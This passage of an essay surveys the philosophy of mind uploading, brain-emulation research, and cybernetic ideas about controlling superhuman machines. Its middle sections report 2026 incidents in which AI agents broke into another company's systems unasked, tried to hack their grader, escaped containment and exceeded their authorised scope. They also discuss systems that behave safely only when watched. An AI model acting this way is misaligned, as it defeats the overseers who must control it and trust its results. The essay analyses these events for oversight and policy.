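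Some things do survive a complete change of matter. Two chess players can write down their position, set it up on another board in another town, and finish the same game. The dispute is largely about whether a person is more like the whirlpool or the chess game.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of the brain of a man called Dave each month with silicon circuits that respond to signals exactly as the tissue did. After 100 months, no brain tissue is left. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills Dave, since each leaves 99 per cent of the system unchanged. If he remains the same person through every operation, he is the same person at the end.

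Someone who rejects this conclusion can say that Dave died in a particular month. If the surgeons work in smaller steps, this means the loss of a single neuron killed him. Or they can say that survival comes in degrees and Dave slowly fades away. Chalmers replies that the everyday replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyday replacement maintains a living brain and Dave ends up without one. Anyone who thinks we are essentially living things can treat the two differently. Still, gradual replacement is the easiest case to accept, because it resembles what already happens to us and does not need the fifth step, since an unbroken process connects Dave to the final system.

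### Scan and destroy

In the second case, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer. Optimists believe the person survives this, while pessimists believe the person dies and a digital twin is created.

Chalmers gives the optimists an argument from speed. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should also survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and replacing everything at once is the limit of this series. But a series without a sharp break can still have very different ends, as noon and midnight do. Pessimists can compare Dave to a ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one. We usually call the result the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. On this view, the intermediate stages preserve identity. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before undergoing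 the procedure.

In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation into new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person would die. Among those who believed that identity depends on psychology, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent death, compared with 12 and 70 per cent among those who believed it depends on biology. The survey had no question about uploading, which also changes the kind of matter a person is made of.

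In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson asks how scanning could bring back a person rather than make a replica. He imagines that two societies have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants a replica to answer its questions, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real man, to attract tourists. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so if this brings Wittgenstein back, the British cannot make a mere replica of him.

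In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker accepts part of this objection. He distinguishes a type from its tokens, as we distinguish the novel *Moby-Dick* from its printed copies. If one copy burns, the novel survives. Walker argues that uploading preserves the type but not the token, and that this loss may be worth accepting.

### Two copies at once

If technicians can make one copy of Dave, they can make two. Each copy will remember his life and have an equal claim to be him. But they cannot both be Dave, because then they would be one person, and they are two. The same problem arises if Dave survives the scan unharmed alongside a single digital copy.

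A common solution is that a person survives as a copy only if there is just one. Olson objects that this makes survival depend on events that have no effect on the survivor. In his example, Martians scan his brain from a distance while he is in the middle of a sentence. If they made a copy, this view implies that he would cease to exist, and someone new with his memories would finish the sentence without noticing anything.

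The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different lesson in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the man's memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that the man had survived. It would be strange if he died because the other half survived as well. Parfit concluded that the man is not identical to either person. He argued that what matters in survival is relation R, which consists mainly of continuity of memory, intention and character, rather than identity. The man has this relation to both people.

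Chalmers considers Parfit's answer the optimist's best reply to the problem of two copies. Suppose a man walks away from a scan and learns that he will die next week while his copy lives on. Parfit accepted the hard conclusion that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in that position would be afraid, though their fear doesn't prove him wrong. His answer also doesn't settle which of the two would own the original man's house.

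*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that transhumanists who say identity is only a matter of patterns must explain why anyone should want to survive as a posthuman, while those who keep the everyday idea of identity must explain how such survival is possible. Parfit's view makes the first problem harder because relation R can weaken. In Moravec's memory-trading minds, little of what matters to the original patient would be left.

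### The animal in the chair

Olson thinks the problem with copies comes from a deeper one. He argues that we are material things, and that a material thing can change all its parts over time but not all at once, so a person can't be sent by telegraph any more than a shoe or a dog can.

Olson's own view is animalism, that each of us is a human animal. *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) starts from the human animal sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so it thinks. You are the only thinking being in the chair, so you are that animal. The animal was once an embryo, and no computer ever was, so you could not become a person in a computer.

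Olson calls animalism "deeply unpopular", and only 17 per cent of the philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured a biological view. One reason is that most people would expect you to go with your cerebrum if surgeons moved it, with all your memories, into another body. Animalism implies that you would stay behind as the breathing body with no memories.

Olson also attacks the claim that a person literally is a pattern. When we rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change, but neither pattern does. People do change, since they fall asleep and wake up. A person could be an instance of a pattern, but this is true of every object and doesn't explain how anyone could move to a computer.

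This is a good argument against carelessly saying that a person is a pattern. Defenders can instead say that a person is a process that the pattern guides, like the chess game, which changes with every move. They then have to explain when a process in a new place is a continuation of the old one. If two pairs of players each finish the same interrupted game, there may be no fact about which pair is playing the original.

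### Simulated storms and simulated minds

This matters to a patient only if the copy is conscious. According to an essay in Nautilus, if microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with them would end a person's life as a conscious being.

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason for doubt in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. The man receives questions in Chinese, looks up the symbols and sends out answers that a native speaker would accept. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle then considered a program that simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is very close to an upload. He replaced the rule book with water pipes and valves connected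 like the speaker's nerve cells. The man opens the right valves and the right answers come out, but Searle argued that there is still no understanding, because simulating a process doesn't reproduce it, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. They answer that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that a single neuron does not understand Chinese either. Chalmers adds that some properties carry over into a simulation, since a simulated computer really does compute. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is one of those properties or is like wetness, which simulated water lacks.

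Chalmers uses Dave's operations to argue that silicon can support consciousness. If it cannot, Dave's experience must either vanish when surgeons replace some tiny part or fade gradually. In both cases he would behave as usual and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone could be so wrong about his own experience. But Dave, like Moravec's patient, would report nothing unusual no matter what he felt, so his reports are weak evidence. The argument gives a reason to doubt Searle's position but does not refute it. Chalmers concedes that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

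### A brain without a body

Another objection is that a brain's pattern is incomplete by itself. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that a creature thinks with its whole body in its surroundings. Hayles's criticism of bodiless information supports this objection.

A fruit fly's behavior depends on the state of its body as well as the wiring of its brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that hungry flies often choose cooler places and well-fed flies choose warmer ones. A map of the brain's wiring does not show whether the fly has eaten. An emulation may also need hormones and other chemical signals from the body, and nobody yet knows which ones it could leave out.

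Engineers can respond by simulating the body as well. Chalmers's imagined upload already has artificial senses and limbs, in the real world or a virtual one. If the objection is right, the pattern is larger and harder to copy, but copying it may still be possible. People also survive paralysis and the loss of limbs, so a person does not need exactly the same body to continue.

### From the fly to the human brain

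Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary will probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. By this test, the predictive computer that Turchin's group imagined would be only a simulation.

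An emulation needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have made complete ones only for small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapping of individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking unfinished in 2025 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Whole female brain (2024), then the whole male central nervous system |
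| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain |

The 2024 fly map contains more than 50 million connections and took 33 person-years of checking by hand. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of over 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced the right response in a neuron that helps extend its mouthparts. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 per cent of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were then correct.

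This is impressive evidence that wiring alone explains a good deal of a fly's behaviour. But the model's neurons fire only when stimulated, and the model leaves out the direct electrical links between cells and most of the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Its connections also have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn.

The company Eon Systems later connected a model based on this work to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the brain model but not the new part, its link to the body. The 2024 map stops at the neck, so something other than mapped wiring had to turn the brain's commands into leg movements.

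The male map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers promptly used it to play *Doom*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined such demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". One demonstration played a rhythm game, but its maker said it worked on a single track and failed on others. In several more, the programmers had trained so much extra software around the connectome that the wiring hardly mattered. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes the harder approach of leaving the wiring untrained. A useful check on any such result is to scramble the connections and see whether the behaviour disappears.

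Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for flies, since *FPGAFly* (2026) runs about 166,700 neurons on one chip. But mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, roughly what recent zebrafish maps cost, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression. The finished model could be much smaller, since *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that the strengths of all the connections in a human brain would take up about 1,000 terabytes.

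But a map shows how many connections two neurons share, not exactly how strong they are. Researchers would have to work out the strengths from recordings of living brains or from the structure itself. Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The record in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent, and light scatters too much in tissue to reach the deeper ones. Inferring the strengths from structure is still unsolved.

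Technicians can map only a dead brain, which they slice into sections tens of nanometres thick. The form of uploading closest to feasible is therefore one that destroys the brain in order to scan it. No working technology exists for gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers by far the safest method.

### What a perfect scan would leave open

Researchers could begin to test whether a scan captures what memory and character depend on by studying flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. A laboratory could measure one fly's habits for several days, map its nervous system and see whether a simulation built from the map turned the same way. Existing models reproduce what flies generally do, which is much easier than reproducing the habits of an individual.

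Whether an upload would be conscious is also a question of fact, but nobody has an instrument that could settle it.

No experiment could settle the disagreement between Olson and Parfit about identity. Suppose everyone agrees that a scan destroyed Dave's brain, and that the resulting copy is conscious and has his memories but none of his matter. Olson thinks there is still a true answer about what happened to Dave, which depends on what kind of thing he was. Parfit thinks anyone who knows these facts already knows everything that matters.

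People can decide how much to care about a future person who has their memories but not their body. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson himself asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it cannot move us into a computer. A dying patient could therefore agree with him about identity and still reasonably choose the scan, provided the copy would be conscious.

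## Can people steer or stop the process?

Vinge thought that nobody could stop the singularity if it was possible at all. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he argued that even if every government were "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought a law against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

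Wiener was more hopeful, believing that people could keep control if they gave machines the right goals and if their own understanding kept pace. But he did not think scientists could hold the technology back. He called the moral position of the field's founders "not very comfortable" in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. He thought that if they refused to do the work, they would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers.

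### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

The American engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous. He thought people could still use them safely, either by confining them physically or by building rules into them.

Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to imprisoning a person in their own house, with only limited access to data from outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Three years for the prisoner would be about 95 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

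The prisoner has plenty of time to think, but he can't make his masters read faster. If they read one page a day, he can spend 2,700 years on each page, yet after a year they will have read only 365 pages. They can also check each page before acting on it. Whether confinement works therefore depends on how much advice the masters take and how well they can check it. Vinge's argument is strongest for advice that is too complicated to check, which is what people would most want from a superhuman machine.

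Vinge's objection to built-in rules is economic. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This overlooks how some rules make a machine more valuable, because buyers want it to do what they ask and leave everything else alone. And if all competitors must obey the same rules, none falls behind. His case therefore rests largely on his belief that nobody could make every competitor obey them.

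He did leave people some influence. Even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which small change is right. Wiener's steersman has more control because he can keep correcting his course.

### What a regulator has to know

Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a controller needs enough different responses. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked what it also needs to know. In their set-up, a system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with some action, and the state and the action together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means making their entropy as small as possible:

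H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes

Here p is the probability of each outcome. H is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions correspond to the system's states. The proof has two steps:

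1. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring whichever is already more common overall, so it is not optimal.
2. In any given state, therefore, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes lead to the same outcome. It can simply pick one of them and always use that.

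The title promises more than this. Consider an overseer who can let an AI system run or switch it off:

| State of the system | Let it run | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Useful work | Nothing |
| Dangerous | Damage | Nothing |

An overseer who always switches the system off always gets the same outcome, so the entropy H is 0 and he is an optimal regulator. His "model" assigns the same action to the safe and dangerous states, so he needs to know nothing about the machine. By this measure he does better than an overseer who runs the system only when it is safe, because that overseer gets two different outcomes. Entropy measures how predictable the outcomes are, not how good they are, so the theorem does not help with Wiener's problem of choosing the right goal.

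Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* claims that any regulator able to confine a system's fluctuations must have a model of that system. The proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not those that are equally successful but needlessly complicated, or those that are merely good enough. It also does not show that people can regulate every system they build.

The table is a better guide to human oversight than the theorem. To benefit from a system's work without suffering the damage it could do, people have to recognize in time whether it is safe or dangerous, but they do not have to follow every step of its reasoning. Wiener asked for more than this, but people may be unable to do even this much. If a dangerous system behaves exactly like a safe one whenever people are watching, they cannot know when to use the switch.

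Conant and Ashby also distinguish between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the cow produce more heat after its blood cools. Usually, though, nerves in the skin sense cold air and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood cools. Correcting an AI system after an accident is like waiting for the blood to cool, while testing it before anyone uses it is more like sensing the cold air.

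The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay roughly constant. If they change slowly, the regulator's model must change with them. Overseers face this difficulty whenever a company replaces an AI system with a more capable one, since what they learned about the old system may not apply to the new one.

### "Someone else will get them first"

If superhuman machines are possible, Vinge's argument from competition makes it likely that somebody will eventually build them, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody can delay them. A delay could be valuable because people might use the time to learn how to control the machines.

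Governments have slowed the spread of other technologies that offered an advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vinge would have predicted that somebody would do this, but gene editing before birth did not become normal medical practice. Biological weapons are the best evidence for Vinge's view, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge programme.

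AI is harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Cloning a person would bring little profit, whereas each improvement in AI brings in money before anyone reaches superintelligence. But the most capable systems require enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to detect than a secret laboratory.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests Vinge's argument on the rivalry between American and Chinese AI companies, which he would probably have thought the most important. It estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from methods that others have already proved, and from leaks. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months'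 less progress to learn from. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These are estimates, and a long enough slowdown would use up any lead. But the estimates show a gap in Vinge's argument. He assumes that others continue at the same speed when the leader slows down, which is wrong if they depend on the leader.

Some critics fear instead that a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Whether a company loses by slowing down depends on whether its rivals must slow down too.

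Warnings about AI can also make restraint harder. Hindustan Times describes a fear that frightening predictions convince governments that AI would give them an overwhelming advantage, which strengthens the case for investing in it.

### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

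The incident is good evidence for both of Wiener's warnings. Agents that attack their grader are pursuing the score instead of the work it was supposed to measure. Human understanding also came late. According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

It is weaker evidence for Vinge's claim about confinement. The agents escaped without being a million times faster than their keepers, which suggests that confinement can fail much sooner than he supposed. But people later contained them, and one failed enclosure does not show that a better one is impossible.

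OpenAI had another containment failure in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways to escape containment. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found that some agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing.

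Overseers depend on monitors to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

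### Pauses of days and weeks

OpenAI's September pause, its second that year, lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry at that moment to racing drivers who have to slow down behind a safety car. Race officials enforce that rule, but AI companies had no formal agreement, as Siegler noted.

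OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts against Vinge's view that competition favours machines without strict rules, because the model's failure to respect limits kept it off the market. But the delay was short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to the newsletter *AI #196*.

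These events show that a leading company can stop briefly while its rivals carry on, but not that it could stop for years. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and a longer pause would presumably hurt its competitive position more.

### Pacing the frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, called for a more careful rate of progress, and Amodei adopted its name and goal in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

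Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* is close to Wiener's answer, since its purpose is to let understanding catch up with the technology.

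On 30 November Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had begun moving more than 100 employees to safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market earlier that month. Its decision is good evidence that a company can slow down before an accident forces it to, though it tells us little about what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

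Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is only partly right. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each split atom sets off fewer others, which lowers the loop gain. A waiting period makes each round longer but leaves the gain unchanged, unless people use the time to find faults and hold the model back.

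Even so, a fixed wait would greatly affect a runaway in which each generation takes less time than the last. In Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many generations fit into four years. A 60-day wait for each generation would add 600 days to ten generations, and infinitely many could no longer fit into a finite time. Growth could still be very fast, but people would have at least 60 days to examine each new machine.

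A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the proposal's reasoning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Ashby's law can be read in a similar way, since overseers who cannot increase their own range of responses can limit what the machine is able to do.

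OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous. OpenAI's other criterion, whether people can still monitor the model, is closer to what an overseer needs.

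Critics doubt that any of these measures are strong enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports embedded evaluators but criticizes companies for not giving them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

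### The accord and the brakes

The American government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

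The companies met government officials on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Until then, there is little to judge the accord by. It shows that rivals can agree on common procedures, but it does not oblige any of them to stop if an auditor finds something dangerous.

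iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump does not share the fear of losing control and maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI. Vinge would have agreed about the brakes. But his claim was that progress would continue even if governments were terrified and tried to stop it, and in 2026 the American government did not try. Its refusal makes a long delay less likely without showing that one is impossible.

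## How far do these ideas descend from cybernetics?

Wiener's warnings and Ashby's law fit today's arguments about controlling machines well, but this doesn't prove that the idea of the singularity came from cybernetics. Two people can reach the same idea separately, or take it from a common source. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays about his field, the American computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that influence depends on what people actually read, and that a diligent historian can check this by looking up what they cited.

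A citation is good evidence that an author knew an earlier work, but not that their main idea came from it. Personal contact shows that an idea could have passed between two people. A shared concept is weaker evidence, since both people may have learned it from someone else, and a mere resemblance may be a coincidence.

### Turchin, the cyborg and Good

Turchin's work descends most clearly from cybernetics. He subtitled *The Phenomenon of Science* "a cybernetic approach to human evolution", and he and Joslyn used the word "cybernetic" in the title of their manifesto. Clynes and Kline took both the name and the definition of the cyborg from cybernetics, since they defined it by homeostasis. The American physiologist Walter Cannon had named homeostasis in the 1920s, a little before cybernetics became a field. Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier" but gave it a new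 meaning.

Good's connection to cybernetics is harder to judge. Wellcome Collection's *Bates, John A.V., and the Ratio Club* lists him as a member of the club, though not one of the first. Ashby was there from the start. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* quotes Ashby's journal for September 1949, which says the group admitted "no professors and only young people". Ashby was 46 and wondered how he had got in.

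According to *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, British cybernetics began independently of the American version, and the club's letter of invitation referred to people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". The founders considered naming the club after the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had died in 1945. Good had worked with Turing during the war, before cybernetics had a name.

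The notes to Good's 1962 essay support the same conclusion. They include a Polish book on cybernetics and biology, Frank Rosenblatt's papers on the perceptron (an early learning machine made of artificial neurons) and unpublished work by the British cybernetician F. H. George, but nothing by Wiener or Ashby. The essay begins with Turing. When he discussed the "explosive" development of science, Good cited only his own work.

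McCulloch, a member of the American circle, came close to the same idea in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a talk of 1952. He pointed out that von Neumann's machine that builds copies of itself, if it could also learn, could build others better adapted to their surroundings. He suggested that man might be the product of evolving robots, "begotten of simpler robots, back to the primordial slime." McCulloch's machines adapt to their surroundings, whereas Good's design ever more intelligent successors and leave people behind. Good's 1962 notes do not mention the talk.

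### Vinge's thirty sources

Vinge ended *The Coming Technological Singularity* with a list of 30 sources that includes neither Wiener nor Ashby. Nine of the sources are works of science fiction, two of them his own. Good has two entries. The list also includes Ulam's tribute to von Neumann, Moravec's *Mind Children* and *The Society of Mind* by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

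Even Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up comes more from biology than from cybernetics, judging by his references. He compared the internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on earth as a processor of data, except that the internet would run a million times faster and have people as its parts. He didn't mention Turchin, who had published a similar idea sixteen years earlier.

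This is good evidence that Vinge did not work from Wiener's or Ashby's books, but weaker evidence that cybernetics had no effect on him. He wrote of "intelligence amplification" without naming Ashby or Engelbart, so he had probably picked up the phrase secondhand. Cybernetic ideas likely also reached him through science fiction. Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), for example, a novel about machines putting people out of work, mentions Wiener by name.

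Vinge does cite one participant in the Macy conferences, von Neumann, but he took only the word "singularity" from him and no cybernetics.

In 1998 Hanson invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and Heylighen to comment on Vinge's idea. By then, a cybernetician could seem an obvious person to invite to a debate on the singularity, but this is weak evidence of where Vinge had found his ideas five years earlier.

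### The break at Dartmouth

Vinge's references to Minsky and Moravec connect him to artificial intelligence, whose founders had tried to keep their distance from cybernetics. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and later wrote that one reason was to "escape association with" cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He also wanted a bolder name for the project because he had found many of the papers submitted to an earlier collection pedestrian.

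The two groups also worked differently. Ashby built special-purpose machines such as the homeostat, while McCarthy wanted to program general-purpose computers. In his review, McCarthy reports that Minsky said neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, although McCulloch and Pitts had.

McCarthy was recalling events from about thirty years before, and founders often like to think they started afresh. Documents from the time show more overlap with cybernetics. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named Pitts and McCulloch among those who had worked on networks of artificial neurons. The proposal's seven topics did not include cybernetics by name, but one was self-improvement, which the proposal said a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. Artificial intelligence researchers therefore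 planned to study self-improving machines ten years before Good's best-known paper.

Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, used attendees' notes to work out who came. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty participants, including McCulloch, Shannon and Ashby. Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the gunnery problem, was also on the list, but Wiener was not.

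Ashby spoke about the homeostat on 23 July, and his listeners recorded two weaknesses. The machine had no memory of earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle one situation and then another, going back to the first took as long as before. The time it needed to settle also grew exponentially with the number of units. If each extra unit doubled the time, a machine that settled in one minute with four units would need about 17 hours with fourteen. McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search, and Ray Solomonoff noted that Ashby felt the same "but has fewer ideas."

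McCarthy's interest in Ashby's work went beyond listening to a talk. *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), a reading list, shows that Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier appeared in *Automata Studies*, a 1956 collection McCarthy edited with Shannon. The break in name and method was real, but the same people still met and published together.

For several decades, programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules dominated artificial intelligence. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who wrote in 2018 that Wiener's agenda, with its ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control, had since come to dominate under McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence". The neural networks of 2026 also have a documented line of descent from McCulloch and Pitts through Rosenblatt's perceptron. The machines that people now expect to improve themselves therefore descend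 partly from cybernetics, though the expectation itself may not.

### How historians read the connection

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) that cybernetics treated the human mind as a mechanism, and that people misunderstand it when they think it made machines human. Anyone who wants to build a mind or move one into a computer has to assume that the mind is a mechanism. A singularity does not follow from this assumption, because the mind could be a mechanism that nobody can improve very much. The assumption is also older than cybernetics, since the French physician La Mettrie published *Man a Machine* in 1747.

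In *L'Empire cybernétique* (2004), the Quebec sociologist Céline Lafontaine traced the influence of cybernetics much further, through French structuralism and systems theory to posthumanism. Her evidence for structuralism is good, since the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss cited Wiener and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan lectured on cybernetics in 1955. Among posthumanists, her case is strong for Hayles and Wolfe, who wrote about cyberneticians at length. But if every theory that refers to information or systems counts as cybernetic, the label no longer distinguishes the singularity from most of twentieth-century thought.

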